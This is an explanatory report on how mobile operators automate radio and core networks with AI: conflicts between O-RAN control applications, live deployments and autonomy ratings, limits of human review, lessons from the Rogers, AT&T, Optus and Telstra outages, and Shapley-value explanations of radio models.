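*Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) tested such a supervisor in 30 simulated runs with four xApps, which managed handovers, load, coverage and energy. The software grouped related conflicts into episodes and estimated the benefits and drawbacks of intervening in each. It postponed a decision in 66.8% of episodes, intervened in 19.8% and tolerated the conflicts in 13.4%. The net benefit per intervention was 3.9 times as high as when the software always intervened. A supervisor that intervenes only in the clearest cases tends to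 score well on this measure, which doesn't include how much customers suffered in the other 80% of episodes.

A supervisor can also protect a fixed limit. In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026), an energy-saving application and a coverage application both change a cell's transmit power, and the supervisor protects a requirement for the signal strength that phones receive. The supervisor starts only after other software has detected a conflict, so it cannot help with undetected conflicts.

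Detecting conflicts is the harder part because many links between settings and results are hidden. *Learning and Reconstructing Conflicts in O-RAN* (2025) criticised earlier methods for assuming that engineers know all the conflicts beforehand. Its method looks for the hidden links in data. In *Conflict Detection in AI-RAN* (2026), software first learns which settings affect which results, then draws the links as a graph, and finally searches the graph for patterns that match the three kinds of conflict. On the main road, the software might learn that switching Middle off raises the load in North and connect this to the load-balancing application.

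Such software needs examples to learn from, but Wadud and colleagues found that labelled conflict data and complete tests on implicit conflicts were lacking. Adamczyk and Kliks's detector for implicit conflicts works only after performance has dropped, so customers always experience the first occurrence of each conflict.

### Training applications together

Suppliers could also train their applications together so that each learns to allow for the others. In a 2022 simulation that Wadud and colleagues reviewed, an application that set transmit power and another that distributed resource blocks performed better when trained together than when trained separately. But the applications had to exchange more data, and joint training becomes much harder with many applications. Another study in the survey proposed a way for several xApps to cooperate but tested it with only one.

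*xApp Distillation* (2025) proposes a variation in which a new model learns from several finished applications and replaces them all. In the paper's simulations, other remedies caused up to six times as many network outages in some cases. The operator has to retrain the merged model whenever it adds an application, which gives up much of the flexibility that O-RAN is meant to provide. Merging also makes it harder to hold a supplier responsible, since a bad decision no longer comes from any one company's product.

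Cinemre used a scheduler to coordinate xApps that were already trained, which avoided joint training and retraining. This approach suits a market in which suppliers keep their models secret, but it again requires a supervisor.

| Remedy | Conflicts it handles best | Conflicts it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling before deployment | Direct | Indirect and implicit ones in which one application changes another's behaviour |
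| Fixed priorities | Direct, and indirect if engineers have grouped the parameters | Implicit |
| Supervising application | Direct and known indirect | Implicit, until performance drops |
| Joint training or merging | Direct and indirect among the applications in training | Any kind with an application added later, and implicit ones absent from the training simulation |

An operator could combine these remedies by profiling new applications, enforcing priorities for shared parameters and using a supervisor for the rest. On the main road, it would also help if the controller refused to switch the same cell off more than once an hour. Like the reserve of free capacity in the suburb, this limit works even if nobody knows which applications conflict.

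### Conflicts across controllers

Most of this research concerns applications on a single controller. The O-RAN Alliance's *74 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since July 2024* (2024) announced the first conflict report, which covers only conflicts between xApps. An rApp and an xApp can also conflict. If an rApp sets a policy every 15 minutes and an xApp reacts every second, the xApp can act against the policy 900 times before the rApp revises it.

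Neighbouring regions may also have separate controllers. If one controlled North and another controlled Middle, neither would receive all the messages that cause the loop. Wadud and colleagues found no O-RAN specification for resolving such conflicts, so operators have to rely on general management interfaces or on agreements with each other.

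## What operators already let AI do in live networks

Operators already let software change live networks without an engineer approving each change, although researchers have studied conflicts between control applications mostly in simulators and small test networks. T-Mobile US did this on a large scale in January 2026, when Winter Storm Fern hit more than 30 states and left over a million people without power. John Saw, the company's technology chief, said it made about 30,000 antenna adjustments during the storm, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026).

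### Winter Storm Fern

When a base station loses power, neighbouring stations can fill part of the coverage gap by tilting their antennas upwards so that their signals reach further. T-Mobile's "self-organizing network", software that monitors base stations and changes their settings, can tilt the antennas remotely. It also reroutes signals and cuts non-critical power use at sites running on batteries or small generators, according to T-Mobile's *Built Tough* (2025). In Fierce Network's *T-Mobile CTO* (2026), Saw said that the software adapts faster than engineers can, and that bringing them into the loop would "take a while".

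People did the physical work. *T‑Mobile's Readiness in Motion as Widespread Winter Storm Fern Approaches* (2026), the company's log of its response, describes how crews placed more than 1,000 extra portable generators, on top of thousands already in the storm's path. They refuelled generators where the roads were safe and prepared truck-mounted cell sites. On 27 January they were still restoring sites around Nashville and Memphis, where ice and fallen trees blocked access to some areas.

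T-Mobile assessed the result itself, reporting in *Every Second Counts* (2026) that 68% of affected customers had service again within an hour and 98% within eight hours. But Saw gave Reuters figures of about 66% and 90%, according to EconoTimes' *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks* (2026), and neither source explains the difference. The discrepancy matters most for the customers who waited longest, because 10% without service after eight hours is five times as many people as 2%.

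Neither set of figures isolates the software's contribution, since generators also helped restore coverage. T-Mobile could estimate the software's share by replaying the storm in a digital twin with the antennas left in their original positions. The company also said the software helped keep sites running for 250,000 additional minutes. The release does not give the number of sites, so that could mean more than four hours at each of 1,000 sites or 25 minutes at each of 10,000.

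The number of adjustments is also a poor measure of success. During Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, the same system made more than 121,000 antenna tilts, four times as many as in Fern. A high count can mean that the software closed many gaps or that it kept correcting itself, like the two applications that switched a cell off and on along the main road. T-Mobile credits "AI, data and automation" together, so the count does not show how many adjustments came from a learned model rather than fixed rules.

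### Preparing for crowds

T-Mobile has since added Dynamic CX, which prepares the network for crowds. Fierce Network's *T-Mobile claims Level 4.5 autonomy with new AI-powered Dynamic CX* (2026) reports that a team searched public databases and schedules and found more than 40,000 events, such as graduations and festivals, in the United States for 2026. The software raises the capacity of nearby sites before an event and changes the settings back afterwards. During the football World Cup that summer, the network made more than 11,000 automatic adjustments across 12 cities, according to Tomás's *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience* (2026).

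The team also had to resolve a conflict of the kind O-RAN researchers study. A separate T-Mobile module saves energy by putting equipment to sleep at night, when expected traffic is low. If a crowd gathers at midnight, a conflict resolution module checks where the traffic is coming from, and Dynamic CX overrides the energy saving. The priority between the two goals is fixed, which works because T-Mobile's engineers foresaw the conflict.

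### Deployments in Indonesia, Australia and Denmark

The Indonesian operator Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison uses AI agents to handle faults. TM Forum's *Level 4 autonomy starts with showing the value* reports that its system resolves nearly 40% of alarms and incidents without human intervention. In the design Indosat developed with Huawei and other partners, one agent queries a digital twin to find the cause of a fault. Other agents use a language model to write a repair plan, and the system then starts a procedure that compensates for the failed cell. Staff can trace each action. The rest of the alarms and incidents still need people, and may well include the hardest ones.

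Australia's NBN Co, working with Ericsson, automated a narrower task. In some weather, the atmosphere bends radio signals and disrupts wireless connections to homes. Telecoms Tech News (2026) describes an agent that predicts the disruption, finds the cause, carries out a fix and can reverse it automatically. People set the objective, and the agent needs no approval within the "standard operational flow". An overseer would need to know what falls outside that flow, how often that happens and who is on duty when it does.

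The Danish operator TDC NET has used Ericsson's software to manage the energy use of its radio network since May 2024. The software cut the energy needed to send a gigabyte of data by about 5% in the part of the network it targeted and saved an estimated 800 megawatt-hours in 2024, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum*. These figures don't measure how much capacity remained for an emergency.

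Other large operators have people review repairs or approve major changes. In an example from AT&T, agents diagnose an incident and prepare a repair, which an engineer reviews. The company also logs the agents' actions. Its technology chief, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters that full AI control of network operations is still years away because complex failures need human intervention. Deutsche Telekom is extending its agents from the radio network to the whole network but still requires human approval for critical changes (Tomás, 2026, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*).

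These deployments are ahead of most of the industry. The research firm TeckNexus follows 50 operators and found none that had removed the human reviewer from exception handling, Telecoms Tech News reported. Pearce's *Deploying agentic AI in live networks* (2026) cites an industry index that found few genuinely agentic systems in live use. In July, Analysys Mason's *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS* (2026) said many operators were stuck with trials that look convincing in controlled conditions but cannot move to live networks.

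### How an operator gets its level

TM Forum assesses network autonomy one scenario at a time. Each scenario combines one kind of work with one part of the network, such as fault management in the RAN. An assessor scores how far software has taken over each stage of that work. NBN Co received the highest mark in all eight capability areas, which gave it a 4.0 for the scenario assessed. The score does not cover NBN Co's other operations.

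Forty-five operators have assessed themselves with an evaluation tool that TM Forum introduced in 2024, according to Bain's *Is Your Telco Winning the Race to Autonomous Networks*. Bain wrote the report while working with TM Forum on the tool. The operators' scores averaged 3.9 for energy saving, 2.7 for fault management and 1.9 for change management. Change management covers adjustments to equipment and configuration, from setting up a service to upgrading the network, so operators are much readier to automate improving a running network than rebuilding it.

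In June 2025, TM Forum added outside validation. Only evaluators who have completed TM Forum's training may submit an assessment (TM Forum, *DTW Ignite*, 2025). By then, 13 member companies had taken the training, including IBM, which also sells to operators. This validation is more reliable than a self-assessment, but less independent than a regulator's inspection because TM Forum's members include the companies it assesses.

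The validation originally relied on evidence that operators submitted. In March 2026, TM Forum agreed with CAICT, a Chinese government think tank, to add tests on live networks in China, according to Weekly Voice's *TM Forum and CAICT partner to enable live validation* (2026). Such tests could show whether software that earned a 4 based on submitted evidence also works without help during a real fault. Fierce Network reported that TM Forum has found its own evaluation tool too subjective and too general and is working on improvements.

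Ankur Kapoor, T-Mobile's chief network officer, estimated Dynamic CX's "Level 4.5" himself, outside this process. He said he would call the system Level 5 once its calendar contained 99% of events, up from about 95%. But Level 5 covers every service in every area, and Dynamic CX performs one task, so a more complete calendar would make the software more useful without making it Level 5.

### Why the counts differ

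TM Forum's certificates suggest rapid progress, but they cover Levels 2, 3 and 4, so their total is not a count of Level 4 achievements. TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025) reported that TM Forum issued 35 certificates to 21 "operator networks" in November 2025, which brought the total to 48. Eleven of those networks were regional branches of China Mobile and China Telecom, so the 21 networks represent 12 separate companies. Telecoms Tech News reported 40 validations for 17 operators in June 2026, and TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026) reported more than 35 that November.

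Surveys of whole companies show more modest results. The consultancy Accenture found that 79% of operators were still at Level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network.

| Source | What it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TM Forum's certificates | Single scenarios at Levels 2 to 4 | 48 by November 2025, with more awards in 2026 |
| TM Forum's survey of 125 people in 80 companies | Each company overall | 21% at Level 3 or above |
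| TM Forum's general assessment | Operators overall | Most between Levels 2 and 3 |
| Bain | All work in all parts of the network | Most at Levels 1 to 2 |
| Accenture | Operators overall | 79% at Level 0 or 1 |

Much of the gap arises because a level can describe either a single scenario or a whole company. Suppose an operator does seven kinds of work in each of five parts of its network, which makes 35 scenarios. It has reached Level 4 in two of them, Level 2 in ten and Level 1 in the other 23. It can truthfully announce two Level 4 scenarios, although its average level is about 1.5.

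This does not reconcile Accenture's figure with TM Forum's survey, since both describe whole companies. If 79% of operators are at Level 0 or 1 and 21% are at Level 3 or above, none are left for Level 2. The two organisations must have asked different companies or interpreted the levels differently. TM Forum's survey probably drew more respondents from companies that take part in its automation programme, which would raise its result.

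Forecasts differ in a similar way. TM Forum reports that 81% of operators aim for Level 4 or above by 2030, while Accenture found that only 22% expect to reach it. An aim is easy to declare and may cover only a few scenarios. For oversight, a list of the tasks that software performs without approval would be more useful than any of these percentages.

### How much people could review

If engineers had spent two minutes reviewing each of the 30,000 changes during Fern, they would have needed 1,000 hours. Spread evenly over three days, that work would have occupied about 14 reviewers around the clock, or 42 people in three shifts, which a large operator could staff.

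Failures come in bursts, however. If a tenth of the changes came in the worst hour, 14 reviewers would take about seven hours to work through those 3,000 changes. Customers would have no coverage while repairs waited for approval. Two minutes per change may also be too low an estimate. At Indosat, validating a change request took 20 minutes before AI tools cut the time to 10, and at 10 minutes per change the work for Fern would rise to 5,000 hours.

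Reviewing plans instead of single changes would help. If the 30,000 changes belonged to 1,500 plans of 20 changes each, reviewing them at five minutes per plan would take 125 hours. Reviewers could also see whether the tilts made sense together, which is hard to judge one antenna at a time.

Changes for planned events are easier to review. The World Cup lasted 39 days, so T-Mobile's 11,000 adjustments averaged about 280 a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take a little over nine hours a day, slightly more than one person's work. T-Mobile could therefore have engineers approve changes for a match days ahead and let the software act alone in a storm.

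This arrangement is impossible for faster decisions. In a network of 100,000 cells, a model that makes one decision per cell per second, for instance about transmit power, would make 8.64 billion decisions a day. A hundred reviewers, each working eight hours and spending two minutes per decision, could check 24,000 of them, or one in 360,000. Software could check far more. The table shows how many wrong decisions would go unseen each day if every check were perfect.

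| Share of decisions that are wrong | Wrong decisions a day | Unseen with 100 reviewers | Unseen if software checks 1% | Unseen if software checks 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,640,000 | 8,639,976 | 8,553,600 | 7,776,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 86,400 | Nearly all | 85,536 | 77,760 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,640 | Nearly all | About 8,554 | 7,776 |

At the lowest error rate, the hundred reviewers would find one wrong decision every 42 days. In that time, the model would make about 360,000 other wrong decisions.

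Random samples are still useful for measuring how often a model errs. At one error in 1,000, the reviewers would find about 24 a day. If a faulty update doubled the rate, they would find about 48 and probably notice within a day. But they could miss a local fault. If the model started getting 1% of its decisions wrong in just 100 of the cells, it would make 86,400 wrong decisions a day there. The reviewers would see one of these every four days, among the usual 24 errors a day from the rest of the network. They would find the fault sooner if they took more samples from cells where service had worsened.

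In practice, checks also raise false alarms. If software examined 1% of the decisions and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the good ones, it would produce about 86,400 false alarms a day. If the model erred once in a million decisions, the software would also flag about 86 real errors a day. Engineers would have to review about 1,000 false alarms for each real error.

The harm that errors do depends on how they are spread across cells and time, as well as on their number. The 8,640 wrong decisions a day could be one mistake in each of 8,640 cells, which the model corrects a second later and nobody notices. They could also all come from one cell that the model sets wrongly for 2 hours and 24 minutes. An operator can catch the second case without reviewing any decisions by setting an alarm for failed calls in each cell, and can return the cell to conventional rules when the alarm sounds.

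### Has AI already harmed a network?

The public explanations of two recent US outages do not mention AI, so neither outage can count as a documented case of harm by AI. T-Mobile did not disclose what caused an outage that affected customers across the country, according to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile service restored after major outage*. Verizon blamed a "software issue" for a failure that lasted nearly ten hours in January 2026. That wording could cover a learned model, but it is not evidence that one was involved.

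Smaller failures would be harder still to identify. If an automatic tilt left a street without coverage for an hour, residents would notice only a bad connection, and the operator might blame the storm. T-Mobile counted its adjustments during Fern, but its May release does not include how many the system reversed or how many made service worse. Operators could publish those two numbers along with the total. After an outage, they could also list the automated changes made in the preceding hours, the software version that made each one, and whether a person had approved it.

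## Large outages and what they show about the stakes

Rogers in Canada, AT&T in the United States and Optus in Australia have each lost emergency calls after routine maintenance. Investigators traced all three outages to mistakes in how staff configured or changed equipment, not to AI. But a network run by AI would rely on many of the safeguards that failed.

### Rogers: a deleted filter

Rogers carried mobile, home internet and business traffic over one core network of routers, the devices that forward data packets. In July 2022 it had reached the sixth of seven phases in an upgrade of this network. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July, staff cleaning up the configuration of some routers deleted a filter that limited the routing information those routers sent to the core. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for Canada's telecoms regulator, describes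 how the resulting flood of information overloaded the core routers, which had no limit on how much they would accept. They began to fail within two minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted about 26 hours.

The engineers' remote access and most of their phones ran over the failed network. Rogers had to send staff to equipment sites and supply SIM cards from other operators so that staff could talk to each other. At first the engineers could not read the routers' error logs. They had also made several changes that night and began by looking for the fault in the wrong routers. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

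A phone that cannot detect its own network normally calls 9-1-1 over any other available network. Rogers's base stations were still transmitting, so many phones stayed on its network even though it could not connect the call. Some callers got through on older 2G and 3G equipment, or because their newer phones switched to another operator. The public version of the report omits the number of failed emergency calls. Rogers took almost four hours to warn the companies that route 9-1-1 calls, and did not tell customers that removing their SIM card might help.

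Software influenced the decision to skip tests. Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk, but its risk algorithm rated this change as low risk because of earlier successes. Staff therefore did not have to test it in a laboratory or get senior approval. Xona Partners did not describe the algorithm as AI, and it may have been a simple formula.

### AT&T: an automatic shutdown

At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added a new component to the live network to expand its capacity. In its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024), the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, found that a colleague had configured the component wrongly and that nobody had carried out the peer review that company procedures required. The error passed into other equipment, which lacked the controls to stop it. An automatic "Protection Mode" then shut down connections to keep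 the error from reaching further systems, and by 2:45 it had disconnected every device on the network.

The outage affected more than 125 million devices, blocked more than 92 million calls and prevented more than 25,000 calls to 911. It also cut off FirstNet, the service that police, firefighters and ambulance crews use. AT&T restored FirstNet first, by 5:00, but did not notify its users until 5:53.

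Staff removed the faulty component in about two hours, but full recovery took at least 12 hours. When the network came back, all the phones tried to register at once and overwhelmed the systems that admit them. Even if 125 million phones registered evenly over eight hours, the network would have to admit about 4,300 a second. The FCC criticised AT&T for failing to prepare for the recovery from Protection Mode, but did not conclude that using it was a mistake.

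### Optus: a failure limited to emergency calls

In September 2025 the equipment maker Nokia was upgrading 18 firewalls, devices that filter network traffic, for Optus. The first 15 upgrades went well. Before the sixteenth, an Optus engineer decided to isolate the equipment as a precaution, according to CommsDay's account of an independent review by Kerry Schott, republished by the Australian telecoms association TelSoc. Shortly after midnight on 18 September, Nokia's staff locked a gateway without diverting its traffic. Ordinary calls were soon connected by other routes, but most calls to Triple Zero (000), Australia's emergency number, were not.

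Over almost 14 hours, 455 of 605 attempts to call Triple Zero failed. In *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, Chisholm, a senior official, linked the failure to three deaths. In July 2026 the regulator, ACMA (2026), took Optus to court, alleging breaches on 1,005 occasions. ACMA did not explain why this number is higher than Schott's.

Nokia's staff had chosen a procedure from 2022 that did not include the diversion, and reviewers missed this in three peer reviews. Nokia also rated the change "no impact", which let it bypass a deeper engineering review. Alerts began within minutes, but staff assumed that the planned work had triggered them. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the regional failure.

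Between 10:13 a.m. and 2:11 p.m., five customers reported that they could not reach Triple Zero. Call-centre staff followed a script and did not pass the warnings on. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m., and then restored service within an hour.

An earlier fix probably made the outage worse. Optus had cut the time a phone spends on each emergency call attempt from 600 seconds to 10 so that one model of Google phone would retry failed calls sooner. Schott found this was the most significant technical difference between Optus and other Australian networks. The shorter time appears to have made phones less likely to connect through another operator. Optus has since returned to 600 seconds.

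### Safeguards that an AI-run network would also need

| Safeguard | Rogers | AT&T | Optus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | Audits missed the deletion, and the low rating removed senior approval | Nobody reviewed the configuration | Three reviews missed the absent diversion |
| Trial before full use | No laboratory test of this change | Laboratory tests missed the error | 15 earlier upgrades had succeeded |
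| Reversing the change | No automatic rollback, and 14 hours to find the cause | Two hours, followed by congestion | Minutes, once staff knew about the failure |
| Separate access for repair crews | Missing | Not among the problems the FCC found | Not a problem, since staff could still reach the gateway |
| Emergency calls over other networks | Many phones did not switch | Worked only for phones that attached to another operator | 66 of 605 attempts |

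In an AI-run network, a second agent could review a change in seconds. But if both agents use the same language model, they may overlook the same missing step, as three Nokia engineers did. A fixed rule would be more reliable. For example, the software could block any attempt to lock a gateway until it has confirmed that emergency calls have another route. AT&T adopted a similar rule after its outage, and maintenance work there now cannot start until staff confirm that the required peer reviews are done.

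Trials on a few cells or in a digital twin would matter even more for an AI-run network, because learned models are harder to predict than fixed rules. Rogers and Optus had each made a series of successful changes before their outages, but the change that failed differed from the earlier ones. Optus's contractor locked a gateway during the failed firewall upgrade, which it had not done in six previous upgrades of the same type of firewall.

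A run of successes proves little, even when the steps are identical. If one upgrade in 20 fails, there is still a 46% chance that the first 15 all succeed. An operator that gives an agent more freedom after each success could therefore repeat Rogers's mistake. A change's risk rating should depend mainly on how much the change could break. Xona Partners found that Rogers's new algorithm would have rated the deletion as high risk.

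Software could roll back a change faster than people can, but it would first have to identify the change that caused the outage. If agents make thousands of changes a night, investigators will have far more possible causes to check than Rogers had. One common form of automatic rollback starts when an engineer loses contact with a router before confirming a change. Xona Partners could not tell whether this would have helped at Rogers, where the routers that crashed were not the ones staff had changed.

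The network also has to restart slowly. Rogers had learned this from an outage in April 2021, and in 2022 it let phones reconnect gradually. An agent that restored every connection at full speed could cause the same congestion that AT&T had.

**Access for repair crews.** An operator's right to switch off its AI agents is of little use if the command has to travel over the network they have disabled. Rogers has since built a separate management network and bought backup links from other companies. If AI agents ran in the core, a management network like this would also have to give repair crews access to the agents' logs and the controls for the conventional fallback.

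**Emergency calls.** A phone searches for another operator when its own network disappears, but in all three outages part of the network still seemed to be working. An AI-run network could fail in the same way if its base stations kept transmitting after the agents in the core had stopped setting up calls. The base stations could broadcast a message that emergency calls are unavailable, but Xona Partners noted that this works only with phones that support the message. Operators therefore need to test partial failures as well as complete ones.

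This fallback can work. When Telstra, Australia's largest operator, had an outage in July 2026, rival networks carried about 3,200 more Triple Zero calls from its customers than on an average day, according to Telstra's chief executive (Brady, in *Triple Zero Senate Inquiry, opening statement from Vicki Brady*).

### One model in 10,000 cells

Telstra's outage also shows how one fault can spread through equipment that otherwise works. Staff restarted a time server, which keeps parts of the network synchronised, and its date reset to 2006, according to techpartner.news' *Telstra CEO points to undocumented software change for outage in Senate testimony*. Network equipment proves its identity with digital certificates that are valid only for a set period, so the wrong date made them fail across the network. At the peak, the fault affected about 45% of calls and data sessions.

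Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables many components that would not otherwise fail together. Backup equipment does not help if it relies on the same clock.

A shared AI model creates the same risk. Compare two networks of 10,000 cells. In the first, each cell has its own model, which fails on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. In the second, all the cells share one model, which also fails on one day in 1,000. The average number of cell failures is the same:

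*10,000 × 1/1,000 = 10 a day*

In the first network, about ten cells fail every day, and 30 or more would fail on the same day about once in 11,000 years. The chance that all 10,000 cells fail together is 1/1,000 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10^30,000. In the second network, every cell fails on one day in 1,000, or about once every 2.7 years, and none fail on the other days.

The table adds two arrangements between these extremes.

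| Arrangement | Average cell failures a day | Chance that all cells fail on a given day | How often at least 2,500 cells fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent models | 10 | Practically zero | Practically never |
| Four independent models, each in 2,500 cells | 10 | 1 in a trillion | Once in 250 days |
| 10,000 models, with a tenth of each one's failures due to a cause they all share | 10 | 1 in 10,000 | Once in 27 years |
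| One shared model | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 2.7 years |

All four networks have the same average availability, 99.9%, so a regulator who checked only that figure could not tell them apart. But the harm to customers is very different. When one cell fails, neighbouring cells can often cover part of the gap, as T-Mobile's did during Winter Storm Fern, but this is impossible if all the cells fail at once.

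The third row shows why buying many models may not be enough. If they all learned from the same faulty data or depend on the same clock, they can still fail together. The chance of a joint failure is a tenth of that for a single shared model, but far higher than for independent models.

With four models, large failures become more frequent but smaller. Their effect depends on where the operator uses each model. If one model serves a whole region, that region loses all its cells at once when the model fails, whereas most places keep some coverage if neighbouring cells use different models.

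A shared model also has advantages. The operator can test it more thoroughly than 10,000 separate models, train it on data from every cell and correct a mistake everywhere with one update. Installing new versions in a few cells first reduces the danger from faults that appear quickly. But a fault that depends on a particular date or an unusual traffic pattern could stay hidden until the model is in every cell.

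Keeping systems separate also costs money. After its outage, Rogers decided to build separate core networks for mobile and fixed-line customers, at a planned cost of 261 million Canadian dollars. Xona Partners pointed out that the separation protects customers only if Rogers does not make the same faulty upgrade to both networks at once.

### Preventing slips and spreading errors

In all three outages, people skipped a check or performed it badly, and software can apply a check every time. In a November 2024 public notice, the FCC judged that established practices, such as testing changes before and after installation and preparing a plan to undo them, would probably have prevented AT&T's outage or made it less severe. Most of these practices had existed for about a decade or longer, so the problem was that AT&T did not follow them.

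Automation could also have shortened Optus's outage. Schott found that Optus lacked automated safeguards that should have detected the failed emergency calls within minutes, The Edge Singapore reported. By February 2026, Optus was making about 2,000 Triple Zero test calls a day across small regions (TelSoc, 2026). If these covered 300 regions evenly, each would get a test about every three and a half hours. That is much shorter than 14 hours, but Optus would still need alarms based on real calls to notice a failure within minutes.

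Optus also cut the time it takes to find callers who could not get through, from about 12 hours to 90 minutes. Brady said that each failed emergency call at Telstra automatically started a welfare check and that the company completed 611. But better monitoring does not prevent every failure. Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026) reported a further outage.

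Automatic systems can spread an error before anyone can react. Rogers's core routers began failing two minutes after the deletion, and AT&T's Protection Mode disconnected customers nationwide within three minutes. AI could bring the same speed to faults that now spread slowly. If an engineer applies a wrong setting to one cell every five minutes and a colleague notices after half an hour, the mistake will have reached six cells. Software that changes 100 cells a minute would have reached 3,000 in the same half hour.

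Xona Partners expected automation to make networks more reliable, but advised Rogers to audit its new tools continuously so that their errors or poor data did not cause another outage.

Replacing people with AI agents would not prevent mistakes caused by faulty information. Telstra's maintenance staff followed the correct procedure, but nobody had properly documented an earlier design change that affected how the time server restarted. An AI agent with the same documents would probably have restarted the server in the same way.

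Schott blamed the Optus outage on a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a blog post on her review, objected that the engineers had correctly carried out a procedure their colleagues had approved. The review did not establish why Nokia chose the old procedure. Until someone finds out, an operator that automates this work cannot be sure its software would choose a better one.

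### Keeping staff in practice

Automation can also leave staff less able to take over. If an engineer repairs 200 faults a year and software starts handling 99% of them, the two left are likely to be among the hardest. The engineer has to solve them with much less recent experience of how the network behaves.

The investigations did not measure whether automation had weakened anyone's skills, so they are only indirect evidence for this concern. They do show that staff can struggle in emergencies they have not properly practised. Rogers held drills before 2022, but these did not reveal that staff lacked a reliable way to contact each other or that its operations centre had no backup connection. One of Optus's crisis manuals was more than 40 pages long, and Schott doubted that anyone would read it in a crisis. She preferred a small, trained team that could adapt to events. Surfing Complexity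 welcomed this advice, though it criticised her review.

Xona Partners recommended going beyond "tabletop drills", in which staff talk through an imagined emergency. An operator that ran part of its network without AI for an hour each month to test the fallback could also have engineers find and repair a fault themselves during that hour. That would give an engineer 12 faults a year to practise on, compared with the two that the software leaves.

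## An experiment in explaining radio decisions as they are made

An engineer who takes over from a model during a fault needs to know which measurements affected the model's output. In *XAI-on-RAN* (2025), Basaran and Dressler of the Technical University of Berlin tested a program that supplies this information within milliseconds. It runs on a radio controller as an xApp, beside the AI application it explains. The program uses attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a model's output.

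### Dividing a forecast between two inputs

Suppose that a model forecasts a cell's traffic from the number of connected phones and the current traffic. On an ordinary evening there are 100 phones and 80 megabits per second of traffic. Tonight there are 300 phones and 120 megabits per second, and the model forecasts 240. To divide the responsibility, an engineer runs the model with every combination of ordinary and current values:

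| Phones | Current traffic | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (ordinary) | 80 Mbit/s (ordinary) | 100 Mbit/s |
| 300 (tonight) | 80 Mbit/s (ordinary) | 160 Mbit/s |
| 100 (ordinary) | 120 Mbit/s (tonight) | 140 Mbit/s |
| 300 (tonight) | 120 Mbit/s (tonight) | 240 Mbit/s |

Tonight's forecast is 140 above the ordinary one. If the engineer changes the number of phones first, the forecast rises by 60 (from 100 to 160). If she changes it second, the forecast rises by 100 (from 140 to 240). The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

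- *Phones: (60 + 100) / 2 = 80*
- *Current traffic: (40 + 80) / 2 = 60*

The two shares add up to 140. For *d* inputs, the general formula is

*share of input i = sum over S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]*

Here *S* is any group of the other inputs, |*S*| is its size, and *v(S)* is the output when only the inputs in *S* have tonight's values. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide winnings among a group of players. It is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable inputs get equal shares, an input with no effect gets zero, and an input's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each.

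The result depends on what the engineer compares tonight with. If she chooses an evening with 300 phones and 80 megabits per second of traffic, the phones get a share of 0 and the current traffic gets 80, although the model and its forecast are the same. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore want researchers to state the reference point with every attribution. They also warn that some of the combinations may never occur. If a cell with 300 phones never has ordinary traffic, for example, the model never learned what to forecast for that combination.

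The number of runs doubles with each additional input. Five measurements at each of five moments make 25 inputs and 33.6 million combinations. Running them one after another, at 5.2 milliseconds each, would take two days. SHAP, a widely used family of methods, usually estimates the shares from a sample of the combinations instead.

### What an engineer can learn from the shares

Attributions can expose a faulty sensor. If the phone counter fails and reports zero, the phones' share becomes strongly negative, and an engineer who knows the cell is crowded would check the counter. If the counter sticks at the ordinary value of 100, the phones' share is exactly zero every evening, which is also suspicious.

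They can also reveal that a model relies on something irrelevant. A large share for a base station's serial number would suggest that the model had memorised its training data. A sudden shift is another warning. If the phones' share of the change in the forecast drops overnight from its usual 57% to 10%, an engineer has reason to look for a faulty update or a change in the area.

But the shares add up to 140 whether the real traffic turns out to be 240 or 150, so they do not show whether the forecast was right. They also explain only one forecast in one cell, and the model may behave differently elsewhere. They do not show how several models affect each other, either. Each application's attributions would have looked sensible in the loop that kept switching off a cell on the main road.

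The shares describe how the model uses its inputs, not cause and effect in the network. The phones' share of 80 does not mean that moving 200 phones to another cell would reduce real traffic by 80 megabits per second. This limits the shares' practical value, because an engineer usually wants to know which setting to change. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), a survey, found that researchers often add explanations as an extra without connecting them to such decisions.

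### The Berlin testbed

Basaran and Dressler used one base station and one commercial 5G device mounted on a remote-controlled robot. A graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once, handled the radio signals as well as the AI. The controller ran three xApps. One displayed the cell's performance, one forecast the device's download speed, and one explained the forecasts in four steps:

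1. The forecasting xApp stores its result in a shared database.
2. The explaining xApp receives a notification and fetches the forecast and the measurements behind it.
3. It calculates the attributions.
4. It sends them to a dashboard or saves them in a log.

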